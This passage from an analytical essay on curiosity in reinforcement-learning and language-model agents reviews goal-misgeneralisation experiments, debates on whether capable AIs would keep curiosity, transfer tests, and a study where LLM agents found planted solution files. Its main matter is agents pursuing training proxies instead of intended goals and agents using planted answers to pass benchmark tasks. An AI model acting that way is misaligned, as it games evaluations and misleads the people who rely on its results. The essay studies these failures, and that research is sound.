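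Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them for something other than what training rewarded. However, the experiment is a weak test of how much reward the agent would give up for a key. The discount was 0.999 per step, so a detour of 20 steps reduced the value of the last chest by only 2%, and one of 100 steps by 9.5%. Langosco and colleagues describe the behaviour and plot the agent's return, but they don't count surplus keys or vary how much reward the agent loses by collecting one. We therefore know only that the agent collected useless keys when doing so lost it little reward. Its attempts to reach the inventory look like plain error.

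The paper acknowledges that other objectives might explain the behaviour equally well, and it doesn't claim that the network searches internally for ways to get keys. The network had no memory and responded only to the current picture. A reflex of approaching anything that looks like a key would explain most of what it did.

An experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) came closer to the test with the sign. The agent moved around a 14 × 14 grid with five apples, five shields and five monsters. An apple gave a reward of 1, and meeting a monster without a shield gave −1. A shield gave no reward, but it destroyed the first monster that touched the agent. Shields were therefore useful only until the agent had destroyed all the monsters.

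Some agents were trained on episodes of only 25 steps, in which monsters were almost always present. In 200-step tests, these agents often destroyed every monster and then kept collecting shields. They collected more shields and fewer apples than agents trained on 200-step episodes, though they didn't ignore apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had already experienced stretches without monsters. Once the monsters were gone, they picked up shields about as often as an agent that moved at random.

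This comparison with random movement makes the result more convincing than the one with keys, because it shows how often an agent would collect shields by accident. Collecting shields also left the agent with fewer apples. But a reflex that responds to the look of an object could keep an agent collecting shields indefinitely, since a shield looks the same whether or not the agent needs it. Such a reflex couldn't sustain a search for new information, because an answer stops being new once the agent has it.

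### How a means becomes an end in training

Langosco and colleagues suggest that training favours such substitutes because the means and the end occur together, so pursuing either earns reward. The means may also be easier to learn, because it comes up more often or has a simpler description. They compare this to evolution, which selected humans for reproductive success and produced people who care more about food and love than about how many descendants they have.

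Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, prove that ordinary training can permit such a substitution even when some training levels penalise it. Suppose an agent can earn at most 1 per level, and 1% of levels contain surplus keys. A policy that gathers every key loses at most 1 on each of those levels and nothing on the others, so its average loss is at most 0.01. Training that ends within 0.01 of the best possible average can therefore end with this policy. The proof shows that this outcome is possible, but not how often it happens.

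Their experiments suggest that it happens easily. Most of their training mazes had 3 keys and 10 chests, while the test mazes had 10 keys and 3 chests. Agents kept pursuing the wrong goal until about 10% of the training mazes were like the test mazes. The threshold varied with the task. In a maze where a mouse had to go to the cheese rather than to a dish that usually lay beside it, 1% was enough. In a platform game tested by Langosco and colleagues, 2% greatly reduced the problem.

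For curiosity, the corresponding training tasks are those in which gathering information lowers the reward and doesn't help with the task. If such tasks are rare, an agent that gathers information only for the task earns almost the same reward as one that gathers it regardless. PAPRIKA is at the other extreme, because its training discouraged unnecessary questions. A designer who wants an agent to explore only as a means should include many tasks that it can finish without gathering information.

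The designer can also have the program search for revealing tasks. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried methods that favour levels with high regret, which is the gap between what the agent earned and the most it could have earned. A key collector has high regret in mazes with few chests, so these methods should give it more of those mazes. This mostly worked, but in keys and chests, one version that used the best score so far on a level as the maximum did worse than ordinary training. Agents rarely did well by chance in mazes with only three chests, so the estimated maximum was too low and the program moved on to other levels. When the researchers supplied the true maximum, the same method worked in every environment as long as training included at least a few revealing levels. Applying this method to curiosity would require knowing how well an agent could do without the surplus information,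 which is easy for two levers and hard for open-ended research.

An agent's value function can't replace behavioural tests, because it may not match the goal the agent pursues. In the platform game, the agent trained on levels where a coin always lay beside the wall at the right-hand end. Langosco and colleagues found that its value function rated positions by the wall highly whether or not a coin was there. But when they made the wall permeable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got that far and kept going right. The policy had learned something different from the value function that trained it. A high estimated value for unopened boxes would therefore not prove that an agent is trying to open them.

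### Asking for a number it already has

Shah and colleagues also describe a case that involves asking for information. They gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model, ten example dialogues about sums such as x + y − 3. In each dialogue, a computer asks the user for the values of two unknown variables and then gives the answer. They then tested the model on sums with zero to three unknowns.

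When a problem had one or three unknowns, Gopher usually generated the questions it needed. It also generated questions when there were no unknowns, although its instructions were to give the answer once it knew the values of all the variables. Given 6 + 2, it output "What's 6?", received the reply 6, and then output 8.

Gopher asked for a number that was already in the question. That counts as a positive result on a test with useless information, but it plainly isn't curiosity. Shah and colleagues describe the learned goal as asking the user at least one question before answering, which fits all ten examples. They didn't train Gopher by reinforcement learning on this task, and it is an old model, so current ones may well not make the mistake. But the case shows that a test needs to include answers the agent already has, because otherwise a habit of asking could be mistaken for a wish to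 know.

Another example from Shah and colleagues shows the opposite failure. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order it didn't know. In training, an expert bot always visited them in the right order, so following the bot was an easy way to learn it. In the test, the expert was replaced with a bot that always chose a wrong sphere. The agent kept following it and collecting penalties, although it could observe its own reward and could have tried other orders. It had learned to rely on the bot for information, and it didn't look for another source when the bot was wrong.

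### Would a capable mind keep its curiosity?

In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a mind doesn't need to delight in discovery to find the facts it needs, because it can calculate the value of information instead. They are replying to the idea that any sufficiently intelligent AI would want to be curious. That idea relies on what they call a false dilemma, that a mind must either delight in discovery or miss facts it needs, so a superintelligence that lacked this delight would add it to itself.

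They argue that such a mind would gain nothing by making itself enjoy finding things out. People open car doors in order to drive somewhere. A drug that made opening the door delightful wouldn't help them get there, and it might even lead them to keep opening and closing the door instead of driving. Similarly, an AI that wanted only to make titanium cubes would refuse to start valuing discovery for its own sake, because it would expect to make fewer cubes as a result.

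In another of their examples, an AI wants to eat the tastiest possible cheesecake but can't calculate in advance which kind that is. It uses up an entire galaxy trying every plausible recipe. When further improvements become negligible, it turns all the remaining galaxies into the best cheesecake it has found and never tries another. An agent with b = 0 behaves the same way. It may explore on an enormous scale, but it stops when more information would no longer help it achieve its goal.

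The argument explains well why a mind without curiosity wouldn't adopt it, but is weaker for a mind that training has already made curious. Yudkowsky and Soares think that such an AI might replace its drive with a more efficient calculation, so that useless puzzles couldn't distract it. This is plausible if the AI regards curiosity as a tool. But if it values discovery as an end, it should refuse the replacement for the same reason that the cube-maker refuses curiosity. Yudkowsky and Soares allow for this in a footnote, where they limit the pressure towards efficiency to AIs that don't prefer the emotional way of doing things.

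They also concede that language models may "get some instrumental strategies mixed into their terminal values", as humans did. They are more confident that an AI won't have curiosity in its human form than that it will rely on pure calculation.

A commenter on Soares's post replies that a superintelligence can decide to explore by planning ahead, but an AI that is still becoming capable and can't yet plan needs something else to make it explore. A curiosity drive does this by adding to the AI's reward, which lets it improve its skills and its model of the world through free play. The commenter therefore expects powerful minds to have such drives unless designers work hard to prevent it.

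Experiments support the claim that curiosity helps early on. With a curiosity reward, Singh and colleagues' simulated bird ate far more worms, and agents scored far higher in Montezuma's Revenge. But in both cases the agents received the curiosity reward while they learned, so the results don't show that they would value novelty once it was removed.

Early learning also doesn't have to depend on a drive in the agent itself. Go-With-Uncertainty used novelty only in its search, not to reward the final policy. Gwern's points about copied weights and shared experience, made in reply to Soares, suggest that an agent can learn a lot without exploring for itself. These alternatives make a curiosity drive less inevitable, but training may still produce one.

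It is also unclear how broad a learned taste for novelty would be. Participants in an online discussion of Turner's views on reward offered predictions but no measurements. One suggested that complicated environments would reinforce a general rule of trying new things in case they turn out well. Another expected bad experiences to narrow the rule, so that an agent would avoid experiments that seemed likely to corrupt its present values, just as many people are curious about mathematics but not about a life of crime. A participant also pointed out that training would equally reinforce sticking with what already works.

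The shield and key results are better evidence for the commenter's side than the high game scores, because they show trained policies pursuing a means that had become useless. But the effect shrinks or disappears when training includes enough cases where the means has no use. The results also come from small networks that give no sign of calculating what a key or a shield is worth, so they tell us little about minds that can make such calculations.

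Yudkowsky and Soares report no experiments. They point to the chess program Stockfish, which plays better than any human without enjoying its victories. This example shows that a system can perform a task well without enjoying it, but Stockfish's designers built its search procedure deliberately, so the example is weak evidence about which motives training would produce by itself.

An experimenter could test part of this disagreement by giving the levers to a series of increasingly capable agents, all trained with the same curiosity reward. If better reasoners come to rely on calculation, the payoff at which they switch levers on the last pull should fall towards 0.30. If curiosity has become something they value for itself, that payoff should stay above 0.30, even in agents that can explain correctly why the pull is a waste.

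## Moving the agent to a new environment with the reward switched off

The tests with levers and signs change only the value of the agent's information, while moving the agent also changes its environment. A policy that searched every room of one building may do the same in an unfamiliar building, or it may walk into a wall because it learned only a route.

Switching the reward off can mean stopping the task reward, stopping the curiosity reward, or freezing the weights so that neither reward has any effect. Experiments differ in which they do, and many that report successful transfer leave some reward on. Those experiments can show that earlier curiosity was useful, but showing that curious behaviour lasts by itself requires a test without reward.

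### What the agent can take with it

| What moves | What still learns after the move | What it can do | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A frozen policy | Nothing, though the policy may have memory | Explore at once, without reward | Correct a habit that no longer works |
| A frozen policy that guides a new learner | The new learner | Lead the learner to rewards that random actions would miss | Stop exploring by itself when exploring hurts the task |
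| A set of frozen skills | A new policy that draws on them | Keep behaviours that later training would have erased | Choose among the skills without a reward to learn from |
| A curiosity reward that keeps running | The whole policy | Adapt an old agent or train a new one | Show whether curiosity survives without the reward |

The most flexible choice is to run a curiosity reward, designed or learned, in the new environment, but the frozen policy is the better test of whether curiosity persists.

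### Which comparisons make the test fair

If a frozen policy finds 40 of the 60 rooms in a new building, that could be impressive or poor, depending on how many rooms other agents would have found.

A random policy provides a baseline for how much of the building an agent would find by chance. A trained agent can fail to beat it, because a habit that worked in the old building can keep the agent stuck in a corner of the new one, while random actions would eventually get it out.

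Comparing the moved agent with a fresh one, trained only in the new building with the curiosity reward on, shows whether the earlier training saved any effort. The fresh agent should get as much training as the moved agent had in both places combined. Otherwise, the moved agent may do better only because it trained for longer.

The third baseline is a policy trained on task reward in the old building. Any agent trained there learns to walk, turn and open doors, so experiments need this baseline to show that curiosity contributed something more. They omit it more often than any other baseline.

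### Later levels of Mario

Pathak and colleagues trained an agent on Level 1 of Super Mario Bros. with only the curiosity reward from their Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM). After 1.5 million training iterations, it covered an average distance of 711 on that level. They then tested it on the next two levels, both without further training and after more training with the curiosity reward alone.

| Agent | Distance on Level 2 | Distance on Level 3 |
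|---|---|---|
| Trained on Level 1, weights unchanged | 32 | 319 |
| Trained on Level 1, then 1.5 million iterations on the new level | 466 | 98 |
| New agent, 1.5 million iterations | 400 | 12 |
| New agent, 3.5 million (Level 2) or 5 million (Level 3) iterations | 456 | 42 |

The unchanged policy got ten times as far on Level 3 as on Level 2. Level 3 has different enemies and terrain from Level 1, but both are set in daylight, while Level 2 is dark. How well the policy transferred evidently depended on how the screen looked.

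Further training fixed this on Level 2. The moved agent then averaged 466, compared with 456 for a new agent that had more training in total. Pathak and colleagues say the moved agent did better, but the averages don't really support that, because each has a standard error of more than 30. It is safer to conclude that practice on Level 1 helped roughly as much as practice on Level 2 itself, which is still a good result.

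On Level 3, further training made the agent much worse. Pathak and colleagues explain that it reached an obstacle it couldn't pass. It had already learned everything before the obstacle, so it earned almost no curiosity reward, and its policy slowly degenerated as training continued. If this is right, updating the weights on a faded reward destroyed behaviour that freezing them had preserved.

The experiment did not compare the policy with a random policy on the later levels or with one trained on the game's score. Distance is also an easy measure to do well on in a game where a player makes progress by running to the right and jumping. The Level 3 result shows that the policy kept some useful behavior without reward, but a habit of running and jumping would explain it.

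Pathak and colleagues also moved an agent between two maps in the shooting game Doom. It trained on the first map with curiosity alone, then with task reward on a second map that had different walls and textures and a goal at least 350 steps from the start. It learned faster and earned more than a new agent that trained on the second map with both rewards. An agent whose curiosity reward came from errors in predicting raw pixels failed to transfer. This suggests that ICM taught the agent something useful about moving through corridors, but because the task reward was on, the agent didn't have to remain curious. The same limitation applies to the 2025 test by Mantiuk and colleagues in new layouts.

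Burda and colleagues' large-scale study compared how well features from an inverse model and features from a fixed random network help an agent adapt to a new Mario level. Both helped on a level with the same blue background as the first, but only the inverse-model features helped on a level with a different colour scheme. (The two Mario papers disagree about which of the later levels is the dark one.) The curiosity reward stayed on throughout, so these results are about how quickly an agent adapts rather than whether its curiosity lasts.

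### Rewarding rare changes

If an agent's curiosity depends on visit counts, then after seeing hundreds of keys it has no reason to take an interest in another one, even if that key opens a door in a new building. In *Interesting Object, Curious Agent*, Parisi, Dean and colleagues (2021) wanted an agent to stay interested in things that can be used. They compare this to the way people still want to press a doorbell after pressing hundreds before.

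Their method, Change-Based Exploration Transfer (C-BET), pays

r = 1/(N(s′) + N(c)),

where N(s′) counts how often the agent has met the new state and N(c) counts how often it has seen this change in its surroundings. The program computes the change c by subtracting the panoramic view before the action from the panoramic view after it. Turning on the spot leaves the panorama as it was, so it soon counts as a very common change.

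Both counts are in the denominator, so the reward is high only if both are low. An agent that reaches a state it has met twice earns 1/4 if it has seen the change that led there twice, but only 1/100 if it has seen that change 98 times. If the program added 1/N(s′) and 1/N(c) instead, the agent would still earn 0.51 in the second case.

### Why the counts reset at random

Like other count-based rewards, this one fades during training. C-BET's first stage has no task reward to replace it, so once every action yields zero reward, training no longer favors one policy over another.

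Parisi and colleagues use an example with four states to show why resetting the counts to zero at the start of each episode fails as a remedy. Every episode starts in A, from which the agent can go to B or D. After reaching B, it alternates between C and B. Once in D, it stays there until the episode ends.

Suppose an episode in the example has six moves and the Nth visit to a state earns 1/N. This leaves out the change count and discounting.

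| Earlier episodes in the counts | Total for going to B (B, C, B, C, B, C) | Total for going to D (D six times) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.67 | 2.45 |
| One with B | 1.23 | 2.45 |
| One with B and one with D | 1.23 | 0.65 |

If the counts reset after every episode, the first row always applies, so the agent learns to go to B every time and never sees D. If the counts carry over, D becomes the better choice after one episode, and B becomes better again after the next.

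C-BET resets each count at random, with a probability of 0.001 per step, so that the counts never grow so large that the reward disappears. A count lasts 1,000 steps on average, which is longer than any episode in the experiments, so the agent usually starts an episode with some record of earlier ones. Parisi and colleagues recommend a reset probability of at most 1 − γ, because discounting by γ has the same effect on the expected sum of rewards as ending the episode with probability 1 − γ at each step. With their discount of 0.99, the limit is 0.01.

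The reward program stores the counts, and the policy never observes them. Once developers freeze the policy and move it, it cannot tell whether it chose B or D last time unless its own memory carries over between episodes. Without such memory, the best it can do is choose B sometimes and D at other times. Parisi and colleagues accept this and expect an ideal exploration policy to keep some randomness. But a policy that chooses at random at each junction can cover a building fairly well without seeking anything new.

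### The frozen policy in grids and apartments

Parisi and colleagues trained C-BET without task reward in three kinds of small grid world with keys, doors, balls and boxes. They then froze the policy and ran it for 100 episodes in each of ten environments, most of them new. They counted how often it happened to complete the task and how many different changes it caused by picking up, dropping, opening or closing things.

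C-BET's policy caused changes and completed some tasks in all ten environments, including some where the key was hidden in a box, which never happened in training. A policy trained on visit counts did well mainly in environments like those it had trained in. Policies trained with ICM, random network distillation (RND) and a related method, RIDE, performed almost like a random policy, probably because the prediction problems were so easy that the rewards vanished early in training.

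Further tests evaluated C-BET's components separately. Averaged over the ten environments and three choices of training environment, C-BET completed 33.6% of episodes, compared with 28.4% for visit counts with the same random resets and 18.2% for change counts alone. The interest in rare changes therefore helps, but a visit count that doesn't fade achieves most of C-BET's success rate without it.

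The resets matter most when the training environment is monotonous. When trained with resets in only a series of empty rooms, the frozen C-BET policy later completed 11.4% of episodes. A policy trained there for as long on a curiosity reward, but without resets, completed 1.7% and chose among its seven actions almost uniformly at random. It had no exploratory behaviour left to transfer by the time its weights were frozen. Varied training seems to protect against this, because C-BET trained on all three kinds of environment transferred well even without resets.

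One result casts doubt on whether the success rate measures skill at exploring. In the first of the empty rooms, Parisi and colleagues placed a ball that changed to a random colour whenever the agent used its "drop" action. The ball slightly reduced C-BET's later success rate, from 11.4% to 9.8%, but nearly doubled that of the policy trained on visit counts, from 9.7% to 17.9%. The share of actions that the visit-count policy used for opening and closing things fell from 29% to 7%, and it moved forward more often. This different mix of actions was enough to make it look like a better explorer, though it hadn't become any better at telling new places from old ones.

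Another test used Habitat, a simulator with realistic scans of buildings. The agent trained in one apartment, then explored seven new scenes for 500 steps per episode with frozen weights and no reward. C-BET's policy visited more than twice as many positions as any of the other trained policies, and in many scenes the others did worse than random movement.

This is a proper test with the reward switched off, and the comparison with random movement makes it much more informative than the Mario result. It is still unclear why C-BET did better. Its reward gives the agent little for turning on the spot, so part of the advantage may come from moving forward steadily and turning only when blocked.

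### Guiding a new learner

In C-BET's second stage, the frozen policy helps a new one learn a task. A policy network gives each action a score, and the probability of an action is proportional to e raised to its score. C-BET adds the scores of the two networks,

π(task) = softmax(f(new) + f(frozen)),

where softmax is the function that turns scores into probabilities. Training on task reward changes only f(new).

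Suppose the agent is next to a key, and the frozen network scores picking it up at 2 and walking on at 0. At first the new network scores both at about 0, so the agent picks up the key with a probability of 0.88. If the task doesn't need the key, training might raise the new network's score for walking on to 4. The agent then walks on with a probability of 0.88. The frozen network's scores haven't changed, but the new network's scores now outweigh them. Removing the new network would fully restore the old behaviour.

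With this arrangement, agents began close to the best possible performance on most tasks in the grids. Only C-BET solved the task in which balls block two locked doors and the key is in a box, the hardest that any agent solved. For ICM, RND and RIDE, the frozen policy had become random or rigid, so it usually made learning slower than starting from scratch, except on the two easiest tasks.

Even C-BET's guide failed in the largest set of rooms, although it had reached the goal there in some episodes by itself. Parisi and colleagues blame the new network's random starting weights, which disturbed a policy that had been working. They also warn that a guide may lead the agent towards dangerous objects that attracted it during training, and suggest reducing the frozen scores over time when exploration conflicts with the task.

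In *Explore-Go* (2024), a separate agent trained with RND explores for up to 200 steps at the start of each training episode. The main agent takes over from wherever the first one stops, so it practises from a wider range of situations. On Procgen, a collection of 16 games with computer-generated levels, this slowed learning, at least partly because the main agent didn't train on the exploration steps. The paper also cites earlier findings that exploration methods built for a single environment can do badly when every episode has a new level.

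### Saving behaviours before they disappear

A curious agent's final policy may leave out most of what it learned during training. Groth, Wulfmeier and colleagues at DeepMind studied this in *Is Curiosity All You Need?* (2021) with two simulated robots, a small humanoid and an arm with two cubes. Each trained for 100,000 episodes with prediction error as its only reward.

The arm began by pushing both cubes around, then discovered that it could push them up the sloping sides of the bin and grasp them there. After about 15,000 episodes it preferred the red cube, and by 25,000 it could lift a cube without using the slopes. Later it carried cubes out of the workspace, balanced them on their edges, and finally tried to move both at once. The humanoid learned to stay upright, stumbled back and forth, balanced on one leg, and learned to catch itself and sit down before it returned to walking. In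 each case, as the world model learned to predict the current behaviour, the reward for that behaviour fell and the policy switched to another.

Groth and colleagues saved a copy of the policy every 100 episodes. They then gave the arm a new task, lifting the red cube, and let the learner use five frozen copies as extra skills during training. Copies from episodes 10,000 to 30,000 greatly sped up learning. The result was comparable to that of a method that used hand-designed helper rewards for reaching and moving the cube.

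Designers can benefit from saving policies throughout training, since the most useful ones here came from the first third of the run. The experiment is weaker as evidence of transfer, because the arm, the cubes and the bin stayed the same and only the task changed. The new task also suited the arm, which had already spent a long time lifting the red cube. Lifting the blue cube, or a ball, would have been a harder test.

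This kind of transfer also does not preserve a curiosity drive. A frozen copy that lifts cubes does so because lifting was surprising when the program saved the copy. It keeps lifting them long after lifting has stopped being new, because the world model and the reward that made it lift no longer affect it.

### Exploring policies on unseen levels

Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues (2023), in *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL*, compared policies trained to explore with policies trained on task reward in the same Procgen games. They trained both kinds of policy on 200 levels of a game, then tested them on new levels with frozen weights.

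The exploration policy was trained to visit the states it could reach in an episode as evenly as possible. At each step, the reward was the logarithm of the distance between the current image and the second most similar earlier image from the same episode. This reward resets every episode, so it doesn't fade during training.

This kind of reset fails in C-BET's four-state example, where an agent that chooses B can't reach D until the next episode. It can work here because an agent in a maze can turn back and see both branches in one episode, so it doesn't have to leave either for a later episode.

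The team measured how much of its own score each policy lost on new levels:

loss = (training score − new-level score)/training score.

| Game | Policy trained to explore | Policy trained on task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | 1.7% | 38.8% |
| Jumper | 8.5% | 27.5% |
| Miner | 4.3% | 13.1% |

The exploring policy's performance dropped less in every Procgen game except Ninja. Zisselman and colleagues suggest that a network can memorise the route to the goal in each training level, whereas exploring is more varied and doesn't depend on where the goal is.

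The 1.7% figure probably understates the exploring policy's loss. In another set of Maze runs, the team varied which of the similar images the program used for the comparison, and the policy lost between 7.7% and 19.7%. With the second most similar image, the setting the team adopted, it lost 7.7%, still far less than 38.8%.

A small drop in performance from old levels to new ones can also mean that the policy never learned much, because a random policy does equally badly on both. Zisselman and colleagues therefore compared the policy with hand-written estimates of the best possible coverage. For Maze they used a wall follower, which covers the whole maze by keeping to one side. The exploring policy reached over 90% of the wall follower's score and visited every reachable square in about 70% of the mazes. It reached about 80% of the estimated best score in Miner and 60% in Jumper, where the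 estimate included places the agent couldn't reach.

The policy also learned to avoid the goal, because reaching it ends the episode and stops the reward. In one example, the agent visited every square in the maze except the goal. *Goal Hijacking* predicts this behaviour, although this agent had no task reward to give up by avoiding the goal.

### Putting the exploring policy to work

An agent that explores a maze but avoids the goal doesn't solve the task, so Zisselman and colleagues combined its exploring policy with ten policies trained on task reward, in a method called ExpGen. On a new level, the agent follows the reward-trained policies when enough of them choose the same action (six of the ten in Maze). Otherwise, the exploring policy takes over for a short, random number of steps, which may bring the agent to a place where enough of the reward-trained policies agree again.

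| Agent | Score on new mazes (maximum 10) |
|---|---|
| One policy trained on task reward | 5.6 |
| The same with memory | 5.4 |
| Ten policies, with random actions when they disagree | 6.2 |
| Ten policies, with the exploring policy when they disagree | 8.2 |

The third row is the important comparison. Random actions helped a little when the agent was unsure, and trained exploration helped far more, so the frozen policy had kept a skill that random movement can't replace. ExpGen also did much better in Heist, where the agent has to find keys, but it scored below a single reward-trained policy in Plunder and Leaper.

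Training one policy on a weighted sum of the two rewards worked less well than keeping the rewards separate. In Maze, this policy at its best setting beat one trained on task reward alone, but it did not beat ExpGen.

Another of the team's experiments shows how poorly exploration learned from task reward can transfer. They hid the walls and the goal, so the agent saw only its own position. An agent with memory could in principle feel its way along, work out which training maze it was in, and follow the route it remembered. After training on 128 mazes, agents solved 85% of them, but in new mazes they did no better than an untrained policy. The agents had learned from task reward to use their memory for known mazes, but not to search unknown ones. Training on many more mazes might have changed this, since memorising them all would be harder.

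### Telling a drive from a habit of movement

A frozen policy that covers a lot of new ground may be seeking unfamiliar places, or it may move in a way that happens to lead to them. A wall follower, for example, visits every corridor of an ordinary maze without recording where it has been, and it would keep circling the maze after it had seen everything.

A policy has a curiosity drive only if its choices depend on what it has already seen. To test this, an experimenter can let the agent explore the left branch of a junction, then place it back at the junction, facing forward. In another run, the agent explores the right branch first. An agent that seeks new places should take whichever branch it hasn't seen, while one with a habit of turning left should go left both times. Placing the agent by hand matters because a wall follower that walks out of one branch would enter the next one anyway.

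None of the experiments on Mario, the grids, Habitat or Procgen included this test, but some come closer than others.

| Experiment | Reward in the new environment | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Mario, weights unchanged | None | A habit of running and jumping that works in similar scenery |
| Doom, new map | Task reward | Useful skills for moving through corridors |
| C-BET in grids, before task training | None | A habit of handling objects |
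| C-BET in Habitat | None | Efficient movement, possibly a drive |
| Robot arm, new task | Task reward | Reusable skills |
| Exploring policy in Procgen's Maze | None | A general way of covering mazes, possibly a drive |

Parisi and colleagues designed C-BET's interest in objects to be a habit, so that the agent would still be drawn to doorbells after pressing hundreds of them. Their count of different changes doesn't show whether the agent loses interest in an object it has just used. An agent that picked up the same key fifty times would get credit for the first time and no penalty for the rest.

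In Maze, the exploring policy covered much less ground without memory. It may use memory to keep track of visited squares, or only to know which way it was heading, as a wall follower must. The agent also sees the entire maze from above, so it learns very little by walking down a corridor. The result is good evidence that the policy has a transferable way to cover ground, but weaker evidence that it searches for information.

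The best evidence for a drive comes from the camera drone in *Remember to be Curious* (2026), which explored new buildings without reward. It saw only what was in front of it, so moving to new places gave it new information. It explored less with a memory of 16 frames. That is plenty for remembering a heading, so the policy was probably using its longer memory to keep track of places. However, the buildings were all static indoor scans like those it trained on, and the tests lasted only about a thousand steps.

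Even the drone may not value new information for its own sake, because it was trained only to explore and had nothing to gain by stopping in the tests. Researchers could give the frozen policy a competing goal in a new building and increase how much of that goal it must give up to look into another room, as in the test with the sign. They could also continue training the policy on task reward alone and record how long the drone keeps taking detours that no longer help.

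## Testing whether language-model agents investigate unasked

Tests such as PAPRIKA's give a language-model agent a task that requires gathering information, so they can't show whether it would look into something its instructions don't mention. To find out, researchers have placed unexpected information where agents would come across it, given them games without explaining the rules, and run them with no task.

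### Leaving the answer in plain view

Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, placed the complete answer to a task where the agent would come across it, a method they call solution injection. They wanted to measure "environmental curiosity", by which they mean the ability to recognise and investigate observations that are unexpected but relevant. They used three existing sets of tasks:

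- Terminal-Bench has jobs on a Linux command line, such as processing data or administering a system.
- SWE-Bench Verified has real problems reported by software users, which the agent fixes by editing the code.
- AppWorld has everyday errands, such as managing emails and calendars, which the agent does by sending commands to simulated apps.

In the first two, the answer was a file called solution.sh in the agent's working directory. In AppWorld, it was an extra command, described on its help page as one that "returns the complete solution to this task".

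Engländer and colleagues counted a discovery when the agent ran a command that displayed the file's name or the help entry. They counted an interaction when the agent then referred to the answer in a command of its own, such as one to open the file. The two counts distinguish an agent that never lists the files from one that lists them but doesn't follow up.

Each agent attempted every task ten times. If it used the answer in c of n attempts, the chance that at least one of k attempts used it is

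1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. An agent that used the answer in 3 of 10 attempts scores 0.30 for k = 1 and 0.92 for k = 5. The table gives averages over all tasks for k = 1.

| Model | Terminal-Bench: saw / used | SWE-Bench: saw / used | AppWorld: saw / used |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 81.2% / 37.1% | 98.2% / 17.4% | 97.5% / 0.5% |
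| GLM-4.7 | 78.6% / 49.9% | 53.4% / 5.9% | 100% / 0.3% |
| Command A Reasoning, trained on terminal tasks | 79.7% / 50.3% | 93.9% / 14.8% | 90.8% / 6.3% |

With ten attempts per task, gpt-oss-120b used the answer at least once on 82.5% of the Terminal-Bench tasks, so it could use the file on most of them but did so inconsistently. On AppWorld, it used the answer at least once on only 5.3% of tasks. The planted answers raised the model's success rate from 44.5% to 55.9% on Terminal-Bench, and by no more than 3 percentage points on the other two benchmarks.

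Even an agent that cared only about finishing its task should open such a file, because the file is useful and opening it takes one command. The test therefore measures whether agents notice valuable information they weren't looking for. It can't show whether they seek novelty for its own sake or only because it is useful.

### Prompts, reasoning and tools

The 37.1% came from the standard Terminal-Bench prompt in these experiments, which instructed the agent to investigate every file it discovered before starting on the task, so it isn't a rate of unprompted investigation. With a basic prompt that left this instruction out, gpt-oss-120b used the answer in 23.1% of attempts. Telling it to explore first raised the rate to 29.3%, and adding an instruction to be curious raised it only to 30.1%. The instruction to investigate files had the largest effect, and it also gave the best success rate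 on the original tasks without planted answers (44.5%, against 40.0% for the basic prompt).

Longer reasoning helped more. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b used the answer in 11.1% of attempts at its lowest reasoning setting, 27.9% at the middle one and 37.1% at the highest. The model saw the file more often at higher settings, but it also used the answer in more of the attempts in which it saw the file, up from 18% to 46%. On AppWorld, extra reasoning made almost no difference.

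Extra tools had the opposite effect. On SWE-Bench, Engländer and colleagues compared agents that had only a command line with agents that also had a dedicated file editor. They ran both kinds of agent in two scaffolds, which are programs that pass the model's commands to the computer and return the results.

| Model and scaffold | Used the answer, command line only | Used the answer, with editor |
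|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, SWE-agent | 16.0% | 8.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Terminus | 17.4% | 11.3% |
| Command A trained on code repair, SWE-agent | 11.1% | 5.4% |
| Command A trained on code repair, Terminus | 21.5% | 19.0% |

Engländer and colleagues claim that removing the editor roughly doubles the rate, but this is true only in SWE-agent. They also claim that the settings that make agents most curious give the best results on the original tasks, which fits the results for prompts but not for tools. In SWE-agent, gpt-oss-120b solved 5.8% of the original SWE-Bench tasks with the command line alone and 50.8% with the editor. Engländer and colleagues suspect that an agent with an editor starts editing before it examines its surroundings. If so, agents can ignore their surroundings as part of a habit that works very well on ordinary tasks.

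Changing how randomly the model chose its words had a negligible effect. The team also tried three ways of training agents to follow up on what they see, such as removing files mid-run and putting them back later, but none raised the rate.

### Does the habit carry over to other tasks?

Engländer and colleagues also fine-tuned Command A Reasoning on three kinds of task. For each training task, gpt-oss-120b produced five runs, and the team kept only the shortest successful one. As in PAPRIKA, this probably discouraged steps the task didn't need.

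They conclude that training on a narrow range of tasks suppresses environmental curiosity and that this curiosity does not transfer across domains. The last column below divides the share of attempts in which the agent used the answer by the share in which the agent saw it.

| Test | Trained on | Saw the answer | Used it | Used it once seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | Terminal tasks | 79.7% | 50.3% | 63% |
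| Terminal-Bench | AppWorld | 65.2% | 40.8% | 63% |
| Terminal-Bench | Code repair | 72.9% | 47.5% | 65% |
| SWE-Bench | Terminal tasks | 93.9% | 14.8% | 16% |
| SWE-Bench | Code repair | 93.0% | 21.5% | 23% |
| AppWorld | Terminal tasks | 90.8% | 6.3% | 7% |
| AppWorld | AppWorld | 98.4% | 3.7% | 4% |

On Terminal-Bench, the three models followed up on the file at almost the same rate once they had seen it. The models trained on other tasks used it less often because they came across it less often. If curiosity means following up, it transferred rather well here.

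The evidence for the paper's conclusions comes from the other two tests, and it doesn't justify a phrase as strong as "does not transfer." Training on AppWorld made the model less likely, on average over three training runs, to use AppWorld's solution command. On SWE-Bench, the model trained on code repair followed up more often than the one trained on terminal tasks, but that comparison rests on a single training run. The paper gives no follow-up rate for the model before any of this training, so it's unclear how much curiosity each kind of training added or removed.

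### Obedience, honesty or inattention

An agent that leaves an answer file alone may be behaving well. Developers try to train models not to cheat, and a file containing the answer to a test looks like an opportunity to cheat. The AppWorld prompt also instructs the agent to complete errands by using the apps, so running a command that reveals the solution is arguably not what the user asked for.

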